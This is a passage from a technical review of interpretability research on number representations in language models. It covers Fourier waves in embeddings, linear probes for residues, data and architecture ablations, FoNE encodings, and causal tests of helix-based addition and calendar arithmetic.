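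In other words, residues require some wave strength at period T, but no amount of it is enough to guarantee them.

The proof of part 1 groups the numbers by residue and averages the embeddings in each group. Φ_T/N equals the mean squared distance of these averages from the overall average, so if Φ_T is zero, the averages are all equal. Logistic regression, the probe used in the paper, then learns nothing. But the claim isn't strictly true of every linear classifier. If the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are −1, 0, 1 and 0, the even and odd groups have the same average, but a classifier that splits them at 0.5 still gets three of the four right.

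For part 2, Fu and colleagues give an example in which each embedding is a single number,

e(n) = A · r + B · m,

where r is the residue n mod T and m is the number of whole times T goes into n. With T = 10, 347 has r = 7 and m = 34. The table sets A = 1 and compares two values of B, chosen here for easy arithmetic.

| n | r | m | e(n) with B = 0.001 | e(n) with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 347 | 7 | 34 | 7.034 | 41 |
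| 357 | 7 | 35 | 7.035 | 42 |
| 348 | 8 | 34 | 8.034 | 42 |
| 401 | 1 | 40 | 1.040 | 41 |
| 410 | 0 | 41 | 0.041 | 41 |

With B = 0.001, numbers that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, and those that end in 8 lie between 8 and 8.1, so nine cuts along the line separate the ten last digits. With B = 1, position 41, like most other positions, holds ten numbers, one for each last digit. Even the best classifier therefore gets only 109 of the 1,000 last digits right, or 10.9%.

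Φ₁₀ is 8,250 in both cases, because m has the same average for every last digit and so doesn't change the distances between the averages. With B = 1, the wave of period 10 still has about 100 times the power of its neighbours in the spectrum. The published proof uses a B of more than 9A, which makes the neighbours more than 80% as strong as the wave. It therefore proves that the residues can mix even when the wave's power is large, and the smaller B shows that this can also happen when the wave clearly stands out from its neighbours.

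The example works only because both terms lie on the same line. The project page by Fu and colleagues describes A and B as vectors on independent axes, but if they were, a linear probe could read the first axis alone.

### A recurrent network with spikes and unreadable residues

The same thing happens in a real network. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same 10 billion tokens as a transformer. The LSTM's waves of period 10 were stronger than the transformer's, but linear probes on its embeddings did no better than chance for any residue. Probes on the transformer's embeddings reached a kappa of 96 out of 100 for odd or even and 85 for the last digit.

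These scores are for numbers the probe wasn't trained on, so the LSTM's embeddings lack a linear pattern that generalizes to unseen numbers.

Fu and colleagues explain the difference by comparing two kinds of variance. **S**_B measures how far apart the averages of the residue groups are, and **S**_W measures how much the embeddings vary within each group. Along a direction **v**, the separation is

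(**v**ᵀ **S**_B **v**) / (**v**ᵀ **S**_W **v**).

In the best direction, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The Fourier spectrum doesn't show this difference because it sums the power over all entries of the embedding and discards the directions. In the LSTM, the variation within groups was 8,569 times as large in its strongest direction as in its weakest. Under the paper's bounds, the best ratio could then differ by a factor of up to 9 × 8,569, or about 77,000, for the same Φ₁₀.

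Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but giving it residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, lowered the imbalance in the variation from 8,569 to 1,048. Kappa rose from chance to 85 for odd or even and to 39 for the last digit. Fu and colleagues don't establish why the connections help, and the LSTM with residual connections still did worse than the transformer on last digits.

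Recurrent networks can learn circles without this repair if the task requires them. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes a recurrent network that was trained on modular addition and represents each number by sines and cosines of a few frequencies. The LSTM's failure on text therefore doesn't show that recurrence itself rules out circles.

### Removing information from the text

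The next experiments used text from a collection of educational web pages. They changed either the text or how much of it the model could see at once, and kept the transformer and its training method the same. The table gives the scores for the last digit, with kappa converted to ordinary accuracy in the last column.

| Change | Kappa, T = 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 86.9% |
| At most eight number tokens visible together | 77.2 | 79.5% |
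| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 74.8% |
| At most two number tokens visible together | 53.0 | 57.7% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 | 56.5% |
| One number token visible at a time | 45.0 | 50.5% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 | 46.5% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 | 35.9% |
| Numbers resampled at random | near 0 | about 10% |

The spikes stayed almost the same throughout. In the last experiment, Fu and colleagues replaced every number token with a random draw from the number tokens in the collection. This keeps each number's frequency but removes its connection with the surrounding words and other numbers. The spikes remained, but the residues became unreadable. Frequency is therefore enough to produce the spikes, while readable residues depend on information about where each number occurs.

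Swapping keeps some of that information. Fu and colleagues left the words of each text in place and replaced its numbers with numbers that appeared one after another elsewhere in the collection. A recipe might receive the numbers from a football report, in their original order. The model could still learn which numbers tend to follow one another, but it could no longer use the words to predict them. The fall from 85.4 to 28.8 suggests the link between words and numbers matters a great deal. Since 28.8 is above chance, the order of the numbers alone carries some information about last digits.

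To test what the model learns from words without other numbers, Fu and colleagues kept the text unchanged but divided each sequence into segments with one number token each and blocked attention between segments. Kappa was 45.0, so the model can learn a good deal about last digits without ever processing two numbers together. Allowing eight number tokens per segment brought kappa most of the way to its value in the original setup.

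A model with a two-token window, which includes only one neighbour, still reached a kappa of 40.6. Fu and colleagues didn't identify the phrases responsible, but ordinals illustrate how a single neighbour can depend on a number's last digit. The ending "st" follows 21, 31 and 341, while "nd" follows 22, 32 and 342. A model can predict these endings more easily if all numbers with the same last digit share a component in their embeddings. Such a component repeats every ten integers. Training a model to predict text can therefore produce the waves without any arithmetic.

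The experiments don't separate the sources of information perfectly. Dividing a sequence into segments also shortens the text around each number, which by itself lowers kappa. In addition, these models read numbers with more than three digits as several tokens. The boundaries for single number tokens split these numbers, and swapping can put the end of one number next to the start of another. Part of the loss in both experiments may therefore come from breaking up long numbers.

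### Residues other than the last digit

In the original model, kappa was 96.1 for T = 2, 63.5 for T = 5 and 34.9 for T = 4, and near chance for T = 3, 7 and 9. The score for T = 5 is surprisingly low. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5, and a probe can recover the last digit with 86.9% accuracy, yet the probe for T = 5 is only 70.8% accurate.

The probe for T = 5 probably scores low because it has to put 2 and 7 in the same class, but they lie on opposite sides of a circle of period 10. A linear probe needs a wave of period 5 to group them, and that wave may be weaker or noisier. This is another case where a linear probe misses information that the embedding contains.

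Larger pretrained models do much better. Eight of them, with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, had a kappa above 98 for T = 2, 5 and 10. Some could also separate residues unrelated to the decimal system. For T = 3, Llama 3 8B scored 99.8, while GPT-2 was at chance. For T = 7, only DeepSeek-V3 did well, with 84.4. Rounding and last digits can't explain these results, and Fu and colleagues report only that these residues become readable in larger or newer models.

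Models also encode the residues of numbers that span several tokens. Fu and colleagues probed middle-layer hidden states on numbers up to 999,999, and kappa for n mod 1,000 was between 88 and 99 in all seven models they tested.

They trained two of their small models further on addition to check whether the difference matters for arithmetic. The model trained on the original text learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on randomly resampled numbers. This fits the idea that readable residues help, but the second model had never been trained on numbers in a meaningful context, so it probably also lacked other useful knowledge.

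### Architecture and optimizer

The network's design and the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training, also affected the result when the text stayed the same. Fu and colleagues compared two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, on a transformer and two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. The table gives kappa for the last digit.

| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
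| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Neither optimizer was better for all three designs. For the transformer, switching from Muon to AdamW lowered the score about as much as cutting the text into windows of 64 tokens. A low score can therefore result from the training method as well as the text.

Older methods that learn only from which words occur near one another did worse. On the same text, word2vec scored 29.3, and PPMI, which uses a table of co-occurrence counts, scored 27.1. The transformer given one number token at a time scored 45.0, so it learned more about last digits from the surrounding words than word2vec did with access to other numbers.

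### Sums that wrap around at 1,000

A model can also acquire the residues from arithmetic alone, depending on how its tokenizer splits the numbers. Consider 125,347 + 206,851 = 332,198, with each number split into groups of three digits. For the last group, 347 + 851 is 1,198, so the model has to write 198 and carry 1. If the groups line up, every output token satisfies

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1,000,

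where a and b are the corresponding groups of the two inputs. The model has to solve a modular addition at every position, although nobody set it one explicitly. The models in this study also use the same vectors for input and output tokens, so the pressure to produce the right output acts directly on the embeddings.

If two numbers and their sum are all below 1,000, each is a single token and the sum never wraps around to 0. The training examples would be identical if numbers wrapped around at 1,111 instead of 1,000, so they don't favour waves that repeat a whole number of times in 1,000.

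Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on both tasks. With numbers of up to nine digits, both optimizers produced clear spikes and near-perfect probes for T = 2, 5 and 10. With single-token sums, kappa stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights. Only one of the two AdamW runs learned to add unseen pairs.

This helps explain an earlier result from Zhou and colleagues. When they trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on single-token addition, it had no spikes and added less accurately than the pretrained model. Training on addition alone had not produced the encoding that the pretrained model learned from text, and giving the new model a pretrained model's number embeddings was enough to fix the problem.

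To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, Fu and colleagues trained two models on the same six-digit additions. The model with tokens of up to three digits learned the spikes and residues, while the one with tokens of up to six digits learned neither. The longer tokens remove the modular sums, but they also create up to a million number tokens, so each occurs much less often in training. That could also have prevented the second model from learning a common pattern.

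The training method can affect the encoding as much as the task does. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, the model that arranges digits in a pentagonal prism was trained on examples whose written steps were gradually removed. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning showed no obvious pattern.

### Numbers in base 15 and base 16

If the periods come from the way numbers are written, another base should produce different ones. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases:

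| Base | Residues with perfect probes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

They explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. Because 15 is 3 × 5, and 3 and 5 have no common factor, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together determine the remainder after division by 15. A model can therefore split an addition modulo 15 into two smaller ones, just as it can split an addition modulo 10 into one modulo 2 and one modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 cannot be split this way because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so training does not reward learning the smaller residues.

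The results for bases 10 and 15 are good evidence that the base determines which periods a model learns from arithmetic training. The base-16 result is harder to interpret, because that model may have used circles that the probes could not detect. Its Fourier peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied learned addition modulo 113, which is prime and so, like 16, can't be split into smaller coprime factors. That network used circles with periods such as 8.07, which a probe for whole-number residues would miss.

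### Waves from symmetry in the text

These experiments show what a model needs in order to learn readable residues, but not why the encoding takes the form of waves. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, released by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues in February 2026, derives waves from the way words occur together. For two words i and j, let P_ij be the probability that they occur near each other and P_i and P_j their individual probabilities. The theory uses the quantity

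M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)),

which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. In models like word2vec, the principal components of the embeddings correspond to the strongest patterns, or eigenvectors, of this table.

The main assumption is that M_ij depends only on the distance between the two words. January and February should then occur together about as often as November and December, after adjusting for how common each month is. If the words also form a repeating cycle, as the months do, each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves, and plotting a sine against the cosine of the same frequency places the words on a circle.

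On an open series such as years, the ends complicate the calculation, but the components are still waves. Karkada and colleagues found that M falls off roughly exponentially with distance in real text, as exp(−distance/σ). A wave of frequency k then has the amplitude

√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)).

The slowest waves are therefore the strongest.

The theory also helps explain how a model could learn about numbers from segments with only one number token. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The months can get their order from the many other words that are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs near "December" more often than near "August". Words that tend to occur near particular numbers could give numbers their order in the same way.

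However, the theory explains only part of the number encoding. Karkada and colleagues name number lines as an example of an open series but test months, years and places. If M fell off smoothly with the distance between two integers, the amplitude would shrink steadily with frequency. A wave of period 10 would then be weaker than one of period 11, so there would be no spike at period 10. The experiment with resampled numbers points to the same limit. Drawing numbers at random removes any relation between them and their neighbours, so the theory predicts no structure, but the spikes remained.

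A spike beyond what frequency explains requires co-occurrences that follow the decimal system. Perhaps 30 occurs near 40 more often than 33 occurs near 43, even after accounting for how common each number is. That would break the assumed symmetry, because the two pairs are the same distance apart.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry and tested it on months, musical chords and stars. For the months, a rule based only on distance predicted the measured co-occurrences with an R² of 0.87. A similar measurement for integers would show how closely they fit the theory. If the statistics of three-digit numbers in text stayed the same when any digit was turned like a wheel on a combination lock, the theory would predict a separate circle for each digit. These circles would resemble the ones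 that Levy and Geva found, but neither paper tests whether text has this symmetry.

### Building the waves in by hand

Engineers can also give a model the waves from the start. In FoNE, the method of Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, each number becomes a single token whose embedding contains one point per digit,

(cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)), with T = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

For its output, the model similarly produces two entries for each digit of the answer, and a fixed rule picks the digit from 0 to 9 whose point on a circle best matches those entries. The model can therefore write a whole number in one step.

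Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from random starting weights on arithmetic problems written in four number formats. Subword tokens are groups of up to three digits, as in Llama 3. The table shows the share of answers that were exactly correct.

| Number format | Addition with decimals | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
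| Subword tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

With FoNE, the model needed 6,400 examples to reach 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition, compared with 409,600 for the digit and subword formats. FoNE changes both the input and the output, so the gain could come partly from predicting all the digits at once.

Another test compared different periods. Periods based on 2, 5 and 10 gave no clear advantage over 10 alone, and accuracy was almost perfect with both. With only 5, accuracy fell below 5% on all four tasks, because the model could not distinguish digits such as 2 and 7. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the waves of periods 2 and 5 in pretrained models make the encoding more robust.

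The sine and cosine form also helped. When Zhou and colleagues put the digits directly into the embedding, so that 567 became [5, 6, 7], the best accuracy on decimal addition was 99.3% after 100 passes through the data. FoNE, which uses sines and cosines, did better after six passes. Models normally rescale their vectors, which makes 888,888 and 999,999 nearly identical in the direct format. Rescaling doesn't change the angle that a sine and cosine pair represents.

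*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* points out that such an encoding turns addition into a simple local operation. Multiplication has no equally simple rule, which may be why it was FoNE's weakest task.

According to *Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026), FoNE can store at most d/2 digits in a vector with d entries. Standard computer arithmetic reduces this limit to about 15 digits, so Zhou and colleagues split longer numbers into chunks. They left combining FoNE with pretrained language models to future work, so their results don't show that it would improve a model that has already learned waves from text.

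The abstract of *FoNE*, as published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, motivates the method by saying that learned number embeddings mainly reflect how common each number is. The later work by Fu and colleagues, which shares all but one of its authors with *FoNE*, doesn't support this as a general claim. Frequency alone left the residues unreadable, while probes on large pretrained models read them almost perfectly.

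Waves based on powers of ten identify a number's digits but give no separate signal of its overall size. An encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) adds a size signal computed from log₁₀(|x| + 1) and a marker for the sign. This hand-built encoding resembles the combination of compressed magnitude and repeating waves that researchers have found in pretrained models.

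## 2024 to November 2026: whether models compute with these encodings

Only causal interventions can show whether a model computes with the encodings that probes find. An intervention is a strict test only if the researchers predict the particular answer the model will give after it, since damaging a hidden state can also change the model's output.

### Turning a digit by half a circle

Levy and Geva ran such a test on the digit circles they had found in Llama 3 8B. In a prompt like "375 + 0 =", they reversed the part of the hidden state that lies along the two directions of the probe for the tens digit. This moves the digit halfway around its circle, so the 7 should become a 2 and the answer 325. They did this at layer 3 for each digit of the numbers from 0 to 999.

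| Digit changed | Exactly the intended number | Close to the intended number |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

A close answer is off by about one step in the changed digit, such as 335 instead of 325. A random guess would be that close about 19% of the time for the hundreds digit, where one step is an error of up to 100, but only 0.3% of the time for the units digit, where it is an error of 1. The units result is therefore the strongest evidence that the model uses the circles. When Levy and Geva instead moved the hidden state along a single magnitude direction, as Zhu and colleagues had done, the model gave the intended number less than 1% of the time.

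The model still missed the exact number in at least 85% of cases. Levy and Geva suggest that it may have a second encoding of the number, or may pass some information on before layer 3. A wave of period 2 could be the second encoding. Half a turn changes a last digit of 7 into 2, but the wave of period 2 would still mark the number as odd, so the model would lean towards answers ending in 1 or 3. That would explain why so many answers were off by one.

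A model can answer 375 + 0 by copying 375, so the result is evidence that it reads the digit circles when it reproduces a number, but not that it adds with them.

### Addition by rotation in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J adds two numbers below 100. Replacing the model's hidden state at the first number with their helix, a line combined with four circles, preserved most of that state's effect on the answer. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state, so GPT-J seems both able to use these directions and dependent on them for addition.

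They propose that the model adds in four steps, using the Clock method that Nanda and colleagues had found in small networks:

1. GPT-J represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token of the prompt.
3. Feedforward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. Feedforward blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

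For 47 + 38, the third step would turn the pointer on the period-10 circle from 7 to 5 and the pointer on the period-100 circle from 47 to 85.

The evidence for the second and fourth steps is good. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the heads' combined effect on the answer. Eleven of these mainly carry the helices of a and b, and five write the helix of the sum to the output. In some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b reproduces the effect of the last token's hidden state better than 27 principal components do.

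Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at single neurons, the units inside a feedforward block. GPT-J can still answer 80% of the prompts when all but about 1% of these neurons are fixed at their average activity. The inputs to the remaining 1% rise and fall with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced these inputs with waves fitted to them, the model kept about three quarters of its performance.

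The third step, the rotation, remains an inference. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities behind the Clock method, but they couldn't isolate this calculation in the network. They established that the model turns helices for a and b into a helix for the sum. A set of neurons could also do this by recognizing many separate combinations of inputs.

The account fits Llama 3.1 8B less well. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect on that model's answer, and the researchers think the model probably uses a modified method. Its feedforward blocks have a different design, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the hidden state.

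The helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of the model's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. The answers that were 10 too low weren't especially common when the units digits added up to 10 or more, as they should be if the model were forgetting to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the errors arise in the last step, when the model scores possible answers. The scores peak every ten numbers, so 75 and 95 score well when the answer is 85, and they tend to be slightly higher for smaller numbers.

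### Rules of thumb in single neurons

A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had explained arithmetic without any rotation. They studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, as well as Llama 3 8B and 70B. They argue that these models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, each implemented by a neuron, rather than on a general method for adding or on memorized answers.

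When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, one of the active neurons is a neuron in layer 24 that responds to any result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to properties such as an even first number. No single neuron identifies 158, but many raise its score slightly, and it ends up with the highest score.

Nikankin and colleagues found that 1.5% of the neurons in each of the middle and late layers, about 200 per layer, are enough for the model to answer correctly. They recorded which prompts activated each neuron and compared them with the prompts covered by each rule on a list they had drawn up by inspection. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped with the rule's prompts by more than 60%. They were able to assign 91% of the neurons this way.

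They then switched off all the neurons for one rule, which lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts usually fell less. They also switched off neurons chosen for each prompt using only the rules that apply to it. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons assigned to other rules. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

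These tests are good evidence that the neurons matter and that the rules predict when. They are weaker evidence against waves, because many of the rules also describe wave patterns. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2. A neuron for results that end in 8 can get its pattern from waves of periods 10, 5 and 2, and a neuron for results from 150 to 180 could respond to the peak of a slow wave. Nikankin and colleagues consider waves only a partial explanation.

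In both accounts, the model also picks an answer by adding several small contributions to the right number's score. These come from cosines in the Clock method and from neurons in a bag of heuristics. The accounts still differ on how the neurons are organized. If the model adds by rotation, neurons that respond to the same period should work as a group, and their outputs should sum to a vector that points at the correct angle. There is no reason to expect this if the neurons follow unrelated rules.

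### Six months after August

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, which places the months on a circle, uses that circle to calculate with them. They found that to get the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and only then converts 14 to February. It could instead have moved halfway round the circle from August.

To locate the calculation, they searched the hidden state at the last token for a small group of directions that hold one part of the problem. They then swapped the values along these directions between prompts. For example, if October from "six months after October" replaces April in "two months after April", the model should answer December. Just before the feedforward block of layer 18, swapping the month or the number of months gave the predicted answer more than 90% of the time. Just after that block, the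 success rate for swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the final result began to work. The block therefore seems to combine the month and the number of months.

Probes couldn't reliably detect a circle of months at this position until layers 22 to 25, which suggests that the calculation doesn't use one. Failed probes are weak evidence, though, and the swaps between different kinds of prompt are stronger.

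In the first set of swaps, Feucht and colleagues put the result from an addition such as "6 + 8 =" into a calendar prompt. The later layers should turn 14 into February, whatever month the prompt asked about. The model gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours of the day. For months, the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy on such questions.

They also made the opposite swap, putting the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt. The model tended to write 14 and never wrote a month. When two questions had the same answer but different sums, the model wrote different numbers. For March, it wrote 3 with one prompt's result and 15 with another's, so the hidden state at layer 18 must hold the sum and not yet the month.

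The model wrote the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, if answers such as 114 count as 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds when it processes months. An encoding in base-10 waves would produce this error because 100 is a multiple of all six periods they found, from 2 to 100, so the waves are the same for 14 and 114.

The swaps also show where some wrong answers come from. The model often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", but after a swap into an addition prompt, it wrote the correct sum in 63% of these cases. This evidence that the sum was correct doesn't depend on a probe's own calculation, because the model's later layers read the sum and wrote it out. The failure must usually come afterwards, when the model converts the sum (30 in this example) into a month.

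### Twenty-eight shared neurons

The feedforward block in layer 18 has more than 14,000 neurons. Feucht and colleagues found 28 that write mainly into the directions that hold the sum. They tested these neurons by switching them off and, separately, switching off all the others in the block.

| Task | Model unchanged | Only the 28 neurons left in the block | The 28 neurons switched off | Chance |
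|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months, up to 12 later | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 later | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, up to 24 later | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

In all four tasks, removing the 28 neurons, 0.2% of the block, lowered accuracy far more than removing the other 99.8%. Sums and dates therefore both depend heavily on the same few neurons. But accuracy without them was still well above chance, so other layers must contribute. When only the 28 remained, most of the new errors in addition came from pairs of large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons for the slower waves.

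As the sum increases, each neuron activates at regular intervals, with one of the six periods, and writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow pointing to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Removing only these two made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring answer, as expected if the fast waves separate numbers that the slower ones leave close together.

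### Why steering needed so much force

In another test, Feucht and colleagues trained sinusoidal probes on addition prompts and used them to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. The sum for "four months after March" is 7, so turning each pointer to the angle for 6 should change the model's answer from July to June.

This worked on average in all the tasks, but only with each pointer scaled to ten times its length in the original hidden state. The results were also uneven. Steering "seven months after January" succeeded for most target months, while steering "three months after January" largely failed.

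Since the probes were never trained on months, even this uneven success is evidence that both tasks use the same waves. The interventions had to be strong, which suggests that the probes' directions contain only part of what the later layers use. The original sum may remain elsewhere in the hidden state, so the new pointers would have to outweigh it. Štefánik and colleagues found a similar limit when they steered wrong products towards the correct wave pattern, which corrected at most 30% of them.

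Weekdays fitted the account only with an unusual numbering. The swap results made sense if Monday counted as 5, and the steering results made the most sense if Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for either. The two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, and the days from Saturday to the next Friday run from 10 to 16. For weekdays, the researchers steered only the waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which have the same values at 10 as at 0, and at 16 as at 6. Most sums in these prompts are between 10 and 19 under this numbering, so the unsteered part of the hidden state would usually supply the missing ten. This doesn't explain why the model would start from 5.

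### Rules that add up to a rotation

For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, these results largely reconcile the rotation and rules-of-thumb accounts. One neuron with period 5, for example, multiplies two readings of the hidden state, one that responds when the hour is a multiple of 5 and one that responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Alone, this neuron behaves like a rule that responds to one combination of inputs, as Nikankin and colleagues would predict. Together with the other neurons of its period, it produces a pointer at the angle of the sum, as Kantamneni and Tegmark would predict.

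The multiplication may also perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The trigonometric identities need products such as cos a · cos b, and a neuron that multiplies a reading of a by a reading of b can approximate such a product. For the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons separate the inputs this way. In plain addition none of them do, because both readings respond to both numbers, so the exact calculation is still uncertain. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply two readings, and its third step remains unexplained.

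The neurons are less independent than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. They fall into groups by period, and the groups write in orthogonal directions. This supports the part of the rotation account about organization.

It is unknown how far the reconciliation extends. Feucht and colleagues explain one layer of one model and tested only questions that involve adding. They did not examine how the model converts 14 to February. Nikankin and colleagues also covered subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Some of those neurons may follow rules that don't combine into any circle.

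### Four claims about one shape

Interventions on a circle or helix can mislead if the same directions hold several related quantities. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) tests for this. It separates four claims that researchers often make together: that a quantity is decodable, that its encoding has a particular shape, that the shape belongs to this quantity, and that the model's output depends on it. Fu and colleagues had already shown that a Fourier spike can occur without readable residues.

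The study covered addition and multiplication of numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The list had 108 quantities, including the digits of the inputs, the carries and the sum of each column. A case is one quantity at one of five layers of one model.

| Claim | Requirement | Cases that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The average hidden states for different values differ more than chance would allow | 89% of 1,620 |
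| Shape | A named shape, such as a circle or helix, fits much better than a smooth curve | 1,330 went on to the next two tests |
| Owned | The shape's lead over the smooth curve grows after related quantities are removed | 19% of 1,330 |
| Used | Removing the shape's directions changes the right answer's score by at least 0.5 more than removing random directions | about 42% of 1,330 |

The total of 1,620 cases comes from unaltered hidden states, while the total of 1,330 combines three versions of the data, two of them with altered hidden states, so it can count the same quantity up to three times at one layer. The test for decodability is also lenient, because it requires only one direction along which the averages differ. It doesn't measure how often a probe would predict the right value.

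Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. Of the 253 cases with an owned shape, 103 also affected the output, and 46 of those met the strictest standard of evidence for the shape. These 46 include repeated versions and cover 26 different combinations of model, task, layer and quantity.

The last digit of a product can be decoded in all three models, and its values form a shape with repeating waves. But the last digits of the factors already determine it. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 comes from 3 × 7 = 21. When Kumar and colleagues removed the directions for such related quantities, the data no longer supported the shape, so they classified it as inherited. This happened in all 30 last-digit cases that reached this ownership test. Removing the shape's directions still lowered the score of the right answer by 0.78 in GPT-J and 0.82 in Pythia, enough for the directions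 to count as used, but by only 0.40 in Llama. GPT-J and Pythia therefore depend on these directions, but the intervention doesn't show whether they use them for the digit 1 or the product 21.

The sum of the tens column in GPT-J's additions, at layer 20, did pass all four tests. Removing related quantities strengthened the evidence for its shape, and removing the shape changed the model's answer.

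### What "inherited" means

The 81% figure for inherited shapes depends heavily on how Kumar and colleagues define ownership. They count a shape as owned only if its lead over the smooth curve grows when they remove related quantities. They measure this lead in units of log evidence and require a lead of 5 to select a shape. A shape whose lead fell from 3,000 to 1,000 would count as inherited, even though it would still have overwhelming support.

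For some quantities, the test is also certain to classify the shape as inherited. The last digit of a product depends only on the product of the two factors' last digits, so the average hidden state for each value of the digit is a mixture of the averages for that product. Removing the directions for that product therefore removes those for the digit too. Carries depend on column sums in the same way. None of the 217 cases for answer digits and carries had an owned shape, probably in large part because of this arithmetic. Among the other quantities, 23% of the shapes were owned.

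The model's output also depended on similar shares of the owned and inherited shapes (41% and 42%). An inherited shape can therefore be part of the calculation, and the main risk is that researchers mislabel it.

The study qualifies the helix account more than it contradicts it. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus, which combines two circles with different periods. Kumar and colleagues included a helix with one circle among the candidates but did not directly test the version with four.

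The study is narrow. The newest of its three models dates from 2024. All the problems have inputs below 100 and one-token answers, and the model answered each one correctly. Ownership depends on a predetermined list of related quantities, which only 46 of the 108 quantities have. Kumar and colleagues also examined only the final equals sign, where the model assembles its answer, so their results don't apply to the encoding of 347 at its own token.

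The choice of layers matters for Llama. Removing the shapes' directions lowered its addition accuracy by only 2 points on average, compared with 15 in GPT-J. But the five layers tested in Llama (4, 8, 16, 24 and 28) don't include layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues cut accuracy from 95% to 24% by switching off 28 neurons.

### Training the geometry directly

If a model computes with its waves, making them more regular should improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (November 2026), using Llama 3.1 8B and the calendar questions. The questions had intervals of up to 95 months, and the model got only 36.3% of the 1,074 right.

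They trained a small set of added weights in two ways, one using the correct months, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the other using no answers. The objective for the second version applied only to the hidden state at layer 18. It used circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, with separate sets of circles for the starting month and the interval. One term moved the average position for each value towards its exact point on an ideal circle, after adjusting for the size and orientation of the circle in the original model. A second term controlled how widely individual prompts scattered around these averages.

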